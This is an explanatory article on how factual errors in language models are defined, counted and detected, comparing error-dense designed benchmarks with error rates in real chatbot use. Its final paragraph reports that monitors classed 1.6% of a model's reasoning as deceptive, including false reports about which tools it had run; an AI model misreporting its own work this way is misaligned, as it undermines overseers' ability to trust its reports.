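# Factual errors in designed benchmarks and in real use, and false positives in factuality detectors

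## Factual errors, detectors and the argument in outline

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently but state some things that are false. Researchers build test datasets to measure how often this happens, and detectors to mark passages that look wrong so that a person or another program can check, correct or withhold them. Developers usually tune and grade detectors on the test datasets, so it matters how closely those datasets resemble the text that a detector checks in real use. A common worry is that the datasets contain too many factual errors, and that a detector tuned on them will raise mostly false alarms on ordinary conversations. Measurements can settle much of this, but error rates have to be defined first, because two valid rates for the same text can differ by a factor of ten depending on the definition.

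### What counts as a factual error

A factual error is a claim that is presented as true but conflicts with how the world is, or was at the relevant time. A claim here is a single checkable statement from a longer text. "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Rome" is a factual error in an answer to a question, but not in a short story, where nobody presents it as true.

A faithfulness error is a claim that a given source document does not support, whether or not the claim is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where the games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful, because the document supports only the false answer, Mars.

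Outdated statements are harder to classify. In another example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer was correct in 2023 but became a factual error once the Paris games opened, so nobody can label it without knowing the date of the conversation.

A statement is unverifiable if no available evidence settles whether it is true. "The baker in Pudding Lane slept badly on the night before the Great Fire of London" is an example, though it may well be true. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks for detectors differ, gives every claim one of three verdicts relative to a body of evidence: supported, contradicted or undetermined. In its scheme, faithfulness concerns support from a supplied or retrieved document, and factuality concerns consistency with a dated record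 of the world. A detector with only two verdicts has to assign one of them to the sentence about the baker, and it will flag the sentence if it treats missing evidence as a sign of falsehood.

Declining to answer falls outside these groups. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, such as "I don't know". A scoreboard that reports only accuracy does not distinguish abstentions from errors.

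Most of these errors are usually called "hallucinations", but researchers disagree on what the word means. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows a widespread usage that covers both factual errors and faithfulness errors. Bang and colleagues object to that usage. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in its training data ("extrinsic") or in its input ("intrinsic"), and factuality as correctness against outside sources. By their definition, the Tokyo answer is factually wrong but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data, while the Paris answer is a hallucination even though it is true.

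The distinction matters in practice because training a model to refuse when it is unsure reduces hallucination in this narrower sense without adding knowledge, whereas giving it a search tool can correct the Tokyo answer. The distinction is also hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. "Factual error" and "faithfulness error" are the safer terms when the question is whether a detector's flag is right.

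### Units of counting

Suppose a user asks about the Eiffel Tower and receives this invented reply:

> The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the World's Fair of 1889, and construction began in 1887. The tower is made of wrought iron, rises about 330 metres and has three levels for visitors. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930, when the Empire State Building overtook it.

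The reply makes ten claims, and nine are right. The tenth misnames the building that overtook the tower in 1930, which was the Chrysler Building. The error rate is 10% if we count claims and 100% if we count responses that contain any error. It is 5% by words, since the mistaken span (a marked stretch of text) covers three words out of sixty, and 25% by sentences. If the reply was one of five in a conversation and the other four had no errors, then 20% of the responses contain an error, and so does the conversation as a whole.

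Even the count of ten depends on how the text is split. An annotator who treats "in Paris, on the Champ de Mars" as one claim gets nine claims and an error rate of 11%. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn that claim-level results obtained with different splitting rules are not interchangeable.

Real datasets show similar gaps. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six datasets in which human annotators had marked the unsupported words. In one set of short machine-written summaries, annotators had marked 46.6% of the words, and 91% of the summaries contained at least one marked word. Neither number is misleading if its unit is stated.

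If each claim is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a response of *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 4.5% and *n* = 10, this is about 37%. Errors tend to cluster in hard topics, so the true share of responses with an error is usually lower than the formula gives, but still higher than the share of claims that are wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) cautions that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level ones.

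Published claim-level error rates are not always far lower than response-level rates, because the two often count different errors. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the claim-level rate includes minor and major errors, while the response-level rate counts only responses with a major error. The accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows errors in 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses for gpt-5-thinking, and in 12.7% and 22.0% for the older o3. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) kept the restriction to major errors, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) drops it and reports responses with at least one factual error. The response-level figures from 2025 and 2026 therefore measure different quantities.

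### Kinds of detector

A detector is any method that marks a claim, passage or response as factually wrong or unsupported. Detectors differ mainly in the information they use.

Some detectors break a response into claims and look each one up. OpenAI describes one that it used to grade long answers. The model o3 first lists all the factual claims in a response that bear on the prompt. A second instance of o3 then receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the original prompt and response, searches the web, and marks each claim true, false or unsure. Errors can enter at each step, because a listed claim may lack words that fixed its meaning, the search may return the wrong page or nothing, and the second instance may misread a good page. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat the splitting of text into claims as part of the detector rather than as neutral preparation.

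Other detectors compare the text with a source that is already available, such as the article behind a summary. Most are small models trained for this one task. Among those that Huang and Lane tested, MiniCheck and AlignScore label whole sentences, while LettuceDetect labels individual tokens, the words or word fragments that language models process. These detectors check for faithfulness errors. They cannot detect errors in the source itself, and they will flag a true statement that the source does not contain.

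A third family uses no outside evidence and looks for signs that the model was guessing. The simplest signal is the probability that the model assigned to its own words. Another, semantic entropy, groups several answers to the same question by meaning and computes −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. The result is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they diverge. A third signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the current words are correct. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes to catch invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. The paper reports that its method misses many errors that wrongly link two real things, such as the Empire State Building error in the reply above. Probes and token probabilities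 also require access to the model's internals, which companies seldom grant for their commercial models. Confidence is also only indirect evidence of truth, because a model that learned a falsehood thoroughly will repeat it with high confidence.

The last family of detectors consists of LLM judges, which are language models instructed to grade or fact-check another model's output. Qiu and colleagues used fourteen models as judges and gave them half a point for answering "uncertain". This family overlaps with the first, since many judges can search the web. OpenAI had people re-check the claims that one such judge had extracted from ChatGPT responses, and the people agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements by hand, the company concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may be true, but a quarter of the verdicts are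 still in dispute, and every measurement of a detector relies on labels of roughly this kind.

Many of these methods produce a score, and the detector flags any item that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct text. Developers normally choose the threshold using whatever labelled data they have.

### Flags and errors

Each item a detector checks either contains an error or does not, and the detector either flags it or does not. The counts below are for a hypothetical test set of 1,000 claims, half of them wrong.

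| | Claim is wrong | Claim is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 350 (correct flags) | 50 (false positives) | 400 |
| Detector does not flag it | 150 (missed errors) | 450 (correctly passed) | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Four ratios come out of the table:

- Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of items that contain an error: 500 of 1,000, or 50%.
- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of items with errors that the detector flags: 350 of 500, or 70%.
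- The false positive rate is the share of error-free items that the detector flags: 50 of 500, or 10%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that do contain an error: 350 of 400, or 87.5%.

The recall and false positive rate in this example are roughly those that *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports for its best probes on long texts, and it calls this performance insufficient for production use. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false, which here is 50 of 400, or 12.5%. The two are close in this table because half the claims are wrong. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single column, so they can stay the same when the proportion of wrong claims changes. Precision is calculated from a row that includes both columns, so it changes with that proportion.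 The F1 score (here 0.78), which many benchmarks use as their headline number, also changes because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

All four cells must use the same unit, either responses or claims. Suppose a detector flags the correct year 1887 in the Eiffel Tower reply but misses the error about the Empire State Building. This is a correct flag if we count responses, because the reply contains an error, but it is one false positive and one missed error if we count claims.

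### The argument in four premises

With these terms, we can state the worry about false alarms as an argument, and the sections below test each part of it separately against measurements.

1. Designed datasets, whose makers chose, elicited or altered the prompts or answers so that errors would be frequent enough to study, are dense in errors. Qiu and colleagues explain the motive: natural errors are relatively infrequent and costly to annotate. They write errors into correct texts instead, and pair each altered text with its original.
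2. Deployment data, meaning conversations and documents from ordinary use, are less dense in errors. OpenAI selects its factuality prompts from scenarios in which its models are most likely to go wrong, and warns that the resulting rates "do not reflect production prevalence".
3. A detector tuned on designed datasets keeps its thresholds and its tendencies when someone runs it on other text. Huang and Lane describe one detector, PsiloQA, that did best where errors were frequent and flagged far too much where they were rare.
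4. So, on real text, many or most of the detector's flags are false.

All four can be seen together in *HalluPeer* (2026). Its detectors were trained only on synthetic errors in reviews of conference papers. Two experts then read 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, and found 20 that contained such an error, a prevalence of about 1.7%. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only 2% of the sound reviews would still produce about 23 false positives, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

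Low prevalence alone was enough to raise the share of false flags, even though the imaginary detector got no worse at detecting errors, so the conclusion could hold even if the third premise failed. If the third premise is also true, the false positive rate rises on real text and the share of false flags grows further. Saying that "most" flags are false is a stronger claim than saying that "many" are. It requires precision below 50%, and whether a detector's precision falls that low depends on how rare errors are in the text, counted in the same unit as the flags.

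## How designed datasets come to be full of errors

The first premise is that designed datasets are full of errors. Builders deliberately raise the number of errors because a test with few of them measures a detector poorly. They do this in several ways, some of which produce errors much more like a model's ordinary mistakes than others do.

### Why builders want many errors

A detector's recall is measured only on the erroneous items in a test set. The real conference reviews in the *HalluPeer* study contained 20 errors. If a detector caught 14 of them, its measured recall would be 70%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%, so the detector could be either poor or good. If it caught 350 of 500 errors, the same recall would have an interval of 66% to 74%.

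Errors are so rare in those reviews that someone would have to read about 29,000 of them to find 500. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) report in *Factcheck-Bench* that labelling a text of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes, even with a purpose-built tool. At 15 minutes per review, labelling all 29,000 would take over 7,000 hours.

A shortage of errors can also make comparison impossible. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) ran six detection methods on the answers of four small language models to questions from three public datasets, which makes 72 combinations. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. On 50 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, three of the four models made no errors, so AUROC was undefined in 18 of the 72 combinations. Those three models also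 tied, so the questions can't be used to rank them. One method scored 0.93 across all the ARC-Challenge answers, but those answers contained only five errors, all from the fourth model.

### Natural, elicited and synthetic errors

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by how the errors got into them. In natural benchmarks, models carry out an ordinary task and annotators look for errors afterwards. Semi-natural, or elicited, benchmarks also contain errors made by a model, but the builders arranged or selected conditions that make errors likely. PsiloQA, for instance, withholds the context a model needs to answer its questions. In synthetic benchmarks, the builders create the errors or the misleading evidence themselves.

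Natural errors are the most similar to those in real use, but their frequency varies with the model and the task, and dataset builders cannot easily control it. Elicited data over-represent the kinds of errors that the eliciting conditions provoke. Synthetic data may contain traces of the procedure that produced them, so Belikova and Rykov warn that a detector that works well on synthetic data may not work as well on errors that models make on their own.

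Some datasets are hard to classify. Belikova and Rykov list FAVA-Bench as synthetic, while Huang and Lane describe it as about 1,000 human-annotated model responses. The same project also trained a detector, FAVA, on synthetic errors, which may explain the discrepancy.

Many of the best-known datasets date from 2021 to 2024. Their error rates come from models that are now obsolete, but dataset builders still use the same methods.

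### Writing errors on purpose

Builders of synthetic data can set the share of errors at will, and the four datasets described here all set it at about half.

The simplest method is to ask a model for false answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval* by giving ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some background knowledge, and telling it to write a plausible but wrong answer. One of their examples changes "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". They prompted ChatGPT in two ways, then had it choose the more convincing of the two false answers. They did the same for dialogues and news summaries, producing 30,000 false texts in total. For each test item, a program picks either the false text or the original at random, so a detector that guesses will be right about half the time. As a detector, ChatGPT was right on 62.6% of the question-answering items and 58.5% of the summaries.

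Newer datasets more often get their errors from small edits to accurate text. Qiu and colleagues first studied where language models go wrong, and found that they were especially prone to errors in numbers and dates. They then had several models attach facts to the wrong person or place, change numbers, or invent details, at three levels of subtlety. Other models scored the edits, and the dataset includes only those that several of them scored highly. It contains 42,980 pairs, each with one correct and one altered version of a text.

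In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to conversations with a Korean financial chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. Their test set has 404 faithful and 404 unfaithful dialogues, and this 50% share of errors is not based on real use. The kinds of error do have some basis in real use, because the researchers designed them with financial experts and drew on failures of deployed systems. For one kind, they kept a correct answer but replaced the retrieved documents with similar ones that lacked the necessary evidence, which turned the answer into a faithfulness error.

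Builders can also make false examples by rearranging existing data. For *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) paired summaries with unrelated documents and replaced correct answers with other names, dates or numbers from the same passage. The paper's subtitle includes "Real-World Hallucination Detection", but they balanced the 6,500 examples between faithful and unfaithful. To imitate a search engine that returns irrelevant results, they also added ten unrelated passages to each faithful example. They added none to the unfaithful examples, because a stray passage might have supported the false statement. That precaution is reasonable, but a detector trained on this dataset could learn to treat irrelevant passages as a sign that the answer is faithful.

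### Choosing questions that models fail

In a second family of datasets, people make the questions hard and models write the answers. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that you may develop arthritis. They tried the questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Drawing on that experience, they wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. GPT-3 in its best configuration answered 58% of the 817 questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues say that the questions probe a weakness and do not represent a useful task.

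*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that later GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unscreened questions than on the screened ones.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Human annotators wrote each question and looked at answers from four OpenAI models. If none of the four was wrong, the annotator had to write a new question. This rule pushed annotators towards obscure facts, such as the name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985, even though a question could pass when three of the models answered it correctly. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the final questions incorrectly.

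Most of the screening answers came from versions of GPT-4, so the questions might have been hard only for OpenAI's models. Wei and colleagues checked this with Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 36.1% of the questions incorrectly, but it declined to answer another 35.0%. When it answered, it was wrong 55.5% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. Most of the difficulty evidently lay in the questions themselves. The questions are also fixed, so the share of wrong answers can fall as models improve.

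### Filtering answers and prompts

Builders can also collect ordinary answers and keep only the ones that look wrong. Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 for much of Factcheck-Bench. They started with ChatGPT's answers to 1,091 questions from dolly-15k, a collection that employees of the software company Databricks wrote. For each answer they computed a FActScore, an automatic estimate of the share of its claims that retrieved sources support, and kept the 70 answers that scored below 0.2. They added 45 examples from Twitter posts and their own brainstorming, and 94 answers remained after further exclusions. Annotators found factual errors in 61 of these (65%), although only 159 of the 661 claims worth checking (24%) were false.

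The filter was itself a detector, and more than half of its flags were false positives. A score below 0.2 means that the program found support for fewer than one claim in five, but annotators judged only 24 of the 55 answers in the final set that had come through this filter to be false. Weak retrieval is one likely reason. The automatically collected evidence was inconclusive for 222 claims, a third of all those in the dataset, and annotators who searched by hand found that 125 of them were true.

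How far a filter raises the share of errors depends on how much more readily it keeps wrong items than right ones. Suppose that a share *p* of the original items contain an error, and that the filter keeps an item with probability *a* if it contains an error and *b* if it does not. Out of *N* items, *apN* with errors and *b*(1 − *p*)*N* without errors remain. Dividing the first number by the second gives the new odds of an error:

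(*a* / *b*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The filter multiplies the original odds of an error, *p* / (1 − *p*), by *a*/*b*. The new share of errors is *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)), which is also the filter's precision if we treat the filter as an error detector with recall *a* and false positive rate *b*.

If 5% of 1,000 responses contain errors, a filter with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 keeps 45 of the 50 responses with errors and 95 of the 950 without. Responses with errors then make up 45 of the 140 kept, or 32%, although the accuracy of the model that wrote them hasn't changed. The filter has multiplied the odds of an error by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19. A second filter of the same quality would multiply them by nine again and raise the share to 81%, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

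We need to know *a*/*b* to calculate the original share from the filtered one. A second part of HaluEval shows how much uncertainty remains without it. Li and colleagues took 52,000 user queries from an existing training set, had ChatGPT answer each one three times, and kept the 5,000 queries whose answers differed most, on the theory that a model contradicts itself when it is making things up. Annotators found problems in 977 of the 5,000 responses, or 19.5%. The abstract gives this percentage without mentioning the selection, so a reader could take it for ChatGPT's general error rate. The rate for all 52,000 queries would be 1.9% if the filter caught every error, and 19.5% if it worked no better than a random draw. The annotators also counted irrelevant and unverifiable content, so the rate of strictly factual errors was probably lower.

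Filters change the kinds of errors in a dataset as well as their number. A filter that selects for inconsistent answers will tend to miss falsehoods that a model repeats every time, such as the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. According to Bang and colleagues, the successor dataset HaluEval 2.0 also kept the questions that models were most likely to get wrong.

Prompts from real users are not exempt. Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024), in *HaluEval-Wild*, started from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT, and reduced it in stages:

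1. They searched for replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", which often indicate a hard request, and used the matches to train a classifier.
2. The classifier picked out 8,067 queries as likely to cause trouble.
3. GPT-4 sorted these into five categories, including complex reasoning, confused or erroneous queries, and requests for images or sound, and people checked the sorting.
4. The researchers discarded any query that Alpaca, a weak early chatbot, answered without a hallucination, and stopped when each category had 100 queries.

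Alpaca then failed on 99.2% of the 500 remaining queries, as expected given the last step. GPT-4-Turbo, which had no part in that step, failed on 18.6%. Every query came from a real user, but the proportions don't come from real use. Confused queries make up a fifth of the dataset because the researchers wanted 100 of them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not reflect everyday use. The phrase "in the wild" in their title accurately describes where the prompts came from, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about how often models fail in ordinary conversations.

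### How widely the share of errors varies

Even datasets with the same kind of labels have very different error rates. The table shows the average share of words that annotators marked as false or unsupported in each part of Huang and Lane's benchmark.

| Dataset | Type of text | Average length in words | Share of words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summaries | 124.2 | 3.0% |
| RAGTruth | Descriptions of structured data | 182.0 | 4.0% |
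| RAGTruth | Answers based on a supplied text | 131.5 | 4.1% |
| Zhou | Translations | 27.5 | 13.6% |
| FAVA-Bench | Answers to open questions | 278.4 | 14.2% |
| FaithBench | Summaries | 101.2 | 15.4% |
| HalluEntity | Biographies | 182.2 | 22.7% |
| Mu-SHROOM | Answers to open questions | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| Zhou | Summaries | 20.5 | 46.6% |

For summaries alone, the share ranges from 3.0% to 46.6%. Huang and Lane suggest that differences in annotation guidelines and in the models that wrote the texts contribute to such gaps, but their data cannot separate the two. The Zhou summaries come from four summarisation programs that predate ChatGPT, and the weakness of those programs probably explains much of the density of errors. These summaries make up almost a third of Huang and Lane's benchmark, although Huang and Lane state that modern language models wrote its responses.

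RAGTruth, by contrast, is what Belikova and Rykov call a natural dataset, and its summaries average fewer than four marked words each. So the first premise does not hold for every public dataset, at least if we count words rather than whole summaries.

In Cherif's results, the same four models had very different error rates depending on which questions they were asked. The models, which have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each and are tiny by current standards, gave wrong answers to 93% of the questions from TruthfulQA, 74% of those from Natural Questions and 2.5% of those from ARC-Challenge.

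Some of that gap probably comes from the labelling. A program compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, which is straightforward for the multiple-choice questions in ARC-Challenge but can go wrong when a model answers in its own words. Adversarial design doesn't explain all the errors either, because Natural Questions consists of real Google searches and these small models still failed on three-quarters of the sample. The same models did well on ARC-Challenge, even though it is the hard portion of a larger set of science questions, so how error-dense a dataset is depends on the model being tested.

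### The case for dense datasets, and its limits

Datasets dense with errors are still the right choice for several purposes, including stress testing. A bank, for example, can check whether its chatbot will misstate a loan condition before any customer is misinformed. It can test the chatbot on hundreds of such cases in an afternoon, including cases that expose failures ordinary traffic would produce only once in many thousands of conversations.

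Injected errors also come with exact labels, because the dataset's builder knows the original text and which words changed. Qiu and colleagues used these labels to show that almost all of the models they tested were much worse at locating and correcting an error than at detecting that a text contained one. With natural errors, annotators would have had to mark and correct each one by hand.

Hard questions also help to compare models. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA partly because older question sets had become so easy that they no longer separated the leading models. But a dataset screened against one model can be unfair to that model and closely related ones. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful, but they had screened their questions against the largest version of GPT-3, so the screening might have produced the pattern. That explanation is less likely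 because the same pattern appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a family of models not used in the screening, and because larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but involved no misconceptions.

None of these uses requires a realistic share of errors, so the share in such a dataset does not measure a deployed model's error rate. A detector's precision on the dataset does not carry over to real use either. The best precision Emery and colleagues measured was 78%, on a dataset where flagging everything would have given a precision of about 50%.

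Recall and the false positive rate are more robust, and a balanced test can measure both efficiently if its wrong items resemble the wrong items in real use and its sound items resemble the sound ones. Builders have put much more effort into making the wrong items realistic than the sound ones. Qiu and colleagues carefully designed kinds and degrees of error, but they took the sound half of their factual texts largely from Wikipedia passages and reference answers, which they assumed were correct. Emery and colleagues likewise assumed that human-written summaries were faithful. A false positive rate from such a test measures how often a detector wrongly flags edited prose and short reference answers. The rate may be quite different for chatbot replies that mix facts with advice, guesses and jokes.

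## How often errors occur in real use

The second premise is that ordinary conversations contain fewer errors than designed datasets. Few people can test it, because the companies that run the chatbots hold most of the conversations. The best figures come from OpenAI, which has graded its own models on prompts like those of its users, and from a small academic dataset of conversations from 2023. Both support the premise when compared with a synthetic dataset in which half the items are wrong. But the premise fails for some well-known public benchmarks, on which OpenAI's models make fewer errors than they do on prompts like those of its users.

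### ChatGPT prompts in August 2025

OpenAI tested four models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The models could search the web, as ChatGPT does by default. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and checked for minor and major errors. The version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, gpt-5-thinking, got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For its predecessor, o3, the two rates were 12.7% and 22.0%.

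These rates for gpt-5-thinking are far below those in most of the designed datasets described above, including Factcheck-Bench, where 24% of claims were false.

The share of responses with an error of any size is probably well above the 4.8% with a major error. OpenAI's chart of the results also shows that gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response. If the 4.5% error rate for claims pools the claims from all responses, an average response made about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 were wrong. The share of responses with an error would then be 34% if no response had more than one wrong claim, and 4.8% if all the wrong claims fell in the responses with a major error, at about seven each. Neither is likely, so many of the wrong claims were probably minor slips in otherwise sound responses. The prevalence of errors is therefore higher for a detector meant to catch every error than for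 one that looks only for major errors.

How far these numbers can be trusted depends on the grader's accuracy. Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims they checked, and OpenAI concluded that the grader found more errors than the reviewers did. These can't both be true of a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's claims. The grader passed 95.5% of that model's claims, so most of the disagreements in such a sample would be claims that the grader passed and the reviewers marked wrong. The reviewers probably saw a sample with many more flagged claims, in which case the 75% is weak evidence of how often the grader was right on ordinary text.

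Small grading mistakes can greatly distort error rates this low. If the grader marked 2% of the correct claims as errors, that alone would account for about 1.9 of the 4.5 percentage points. Errors the grader missed would instead make the measured rate too low. Nobody outside the company can rerun the test because the conversations are private.

### The same models on public benchmarks

OpenAI ran the same models on three public sets of questions: SimpleQA, LongFact and FActScore. A language model wrote the LongFact questions, which ask for detailed answers about either particular objects, such as people and places, or broad concepts. FActScore is best known as a scoring method, but it also includes questions that ask for biographies of notable people.

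The table shows the production results alongside OpenAI's published benchmark results with and without web search. All numbers are percentages.

| Prompts | Unit | Search | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | Wrong claims | On | 4.5 | 12.7 | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT conversations | Responses with a major error | On | 4.8 | 22.0 | 11.6 | 20.6 |
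| LongFact, concepts | Wrong claims | On | 0.7 | 4.5 | – | – |
| LongFact, objects | Wrong claims | On | 0.8 | 5.1 | – | – |
| FActScore | Wrong claims | On | 1.0 | 5.7 | – | – |
| LongFact, concepts | Wrong claims | Off | 1.1 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| LongFact, objects | Wrong claims | Off | 1.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| FActScore | Wrong claims | Off | 3.7 | 24.2 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| SimpleQA | Wrong answers | Off | 40 | 46 | 47 | 52 |

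SimpleQA fits the second premise well. gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the questions incorrectly, about eight times the share of its ChatGPT responses that contained a major error. The gap comes partly from search, which was off for SimpleQA and on for the ChatGPT prompts. It also comes partly from the screening of the questions and partly from how rarely gpt-5-thinking abstained, which was on only about 5% of them. OpenAI points out that gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller model with much less knowledge, was wrong on only 26% of the questions because it declined 52% of them.

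On LongFact and FActScore, by contrast, models usually had lower error rates than on ChatGPT prompts. With search on in both settings, gpt-5-thinking got 0.7% to 1.0% of its claims wrong on these benchmarks and 4.5% wrong on the ChatGPT prompts. The pattern for o3 is similar. The gap is widest for GPT-4o, which got 0.9% of its claims wrong on LongFact's questions about concepts, even without search, and 12.9% wrong on ChatGPT prompts with search. The one exception in the table is o3 writing biographies without search, where it got nearly a quarter of its claims wrong.

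These ratios are approximate because the graders differed. The grader for the ChatGPT prompts looked for minor errors as well as major ones, and a grader that counts minor errors will report more errors than one that doesn't. For LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI used the two-step o3 grader described earlier, which marks each claim true, false or unsure.

I doubt strictness explains everything, though.

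On LongFact's questions about concepts, o3's error rate was more than six times GPT-4o's, but on ChatGPT prompts the two models' rates were about the same. A stricter grader would raise both rates, but strictness alone seems unlikely to close that gap.

The questions themselves probably matter more. When asked for a detailed answer about a broad concept, the model can choose what to mention and fill several paragraphs with things almost everybody knows. It can't choose which fact to give when a user asks for the deadline for a particular tax form.

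In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real conversations with chatbots and asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each. An automatic checker compared every claim with web pages about the name. It found support for 92.3% of GPT-4o's claims, but the answers averaged about 27 claims each, and Zhao and colleagues warn that many of these may be trivially true. The remaining 7.7% is not an error rate for real use, because users supplied only the names and not the question. It also includes claims that were true but missing from the retrieved pages.

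### Conversations from 2023

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) provides a check that doesn't depend on a company's own grader. The researchers started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from April to August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two user messages, each with a reply, and removed toxic conversations, duplicates, and very short or very long queries. This left about 48,000 conversations.

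They then grouped the conversations by topic and discarded the groups that were mainly requests for stories or code, because replies to such requests are hard to grade objectively. That left about 25,600 conversations. From each remaining group they took the conversations closest to its centre, in proportion to the group's size, for a total of 400 conversations and 800 exchanges. The dataset, AuthenHallu, contains replies from 25 models.

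Human annotators found an error in 251 of the 800 exchanges, or 31.4%. In 157 of these, or 19.6% of all exchanges, the reply conflicted with facts about the world. In another 85 it did not fit the request, and in 9 it was inconsistent with itself or with the conversation. In one published example of a reply that did not fit, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead of giving instructions, which most developers would consider the right thing to do. The 19.6% is therefore the better figure for factual errors.

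Both percentages leave out the stories and code. If we assume that the discarded conversations contained no errors at all, the rate for the full 48,000 is

31.4% × 25,600 / 48,000 ≈ 17%

and the rate for factual errors falls to about 10%. The assumption is too generous, since chatbots in 2023 certainly wrote faulty code, so these are lower limits. If the discarded half was as bad as the other half, the rates stay at 31.4% and 19.6%. The truth for factual errors is probably nearer the lower limit, because a story presents little as true. Code can still contain factual errors, for example when it calls a function that doesn't exist.

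The sample also contains few unusual requests, because conversations near the centre of a topic are typical ones. Some of the questions look more like tests than real needs, including a variant of the puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations with only moderate agreement (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and one of them labelled the other 200 alone.

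AuthenHallu shows that errors cluster within conversations. The 251 exchanges with errors came from 163 conversations, so in 88 conversations both replies contained an error. If errors had occurred independently, there would have been about 39 such conversations. Clustering also lowered the prevalence for a detector that works on whole conversations, from an expected 53% to 40.8%.

Ren and colleagues also used six open-weight models as detectors on the same exchanges. Depending on the model, 54% to 63% of the flags were correct, and 28% to 72% of the errors were caught. So more than a third of each model's flags were false, even in a sample where almost a third of the exchanges contained an error.

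### Later figures from OpenAI

OpenAI repeated its production test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and found that the new model performed as well as its predecessors or slightly better. In the launch announcement, OpenAI reported that errors appeared in 30% fewer responses than with GPT-5.1, with search on and reasoning effort set to maximum. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that the share of responses with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.2%.

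Only models tested in the same round are comparable, so these numbers and the ones from August do not show a trend. Lyubimova, in *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, reads the December charts as showing that gpt-5-thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. If this second-hand reading is right, the same model's claim-level error rate was a quarter of the August figure, while its response-level rate was 50% higher. The model can hardly have become both much more and much less accurate, so a better explanation is a change in the prompts, the grader or the way it split responses into claims.

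OpenAI also used automatic monitors to check GPT-5.2's reasoning in large samples of traffic from before the release, and classed 1.6% of it as deceptive. That category includes invented facts and citations, as well as false reports about which tools the model had run. It excludes honest mistakes, so the 1.6% is not an error rate in the sense used here.

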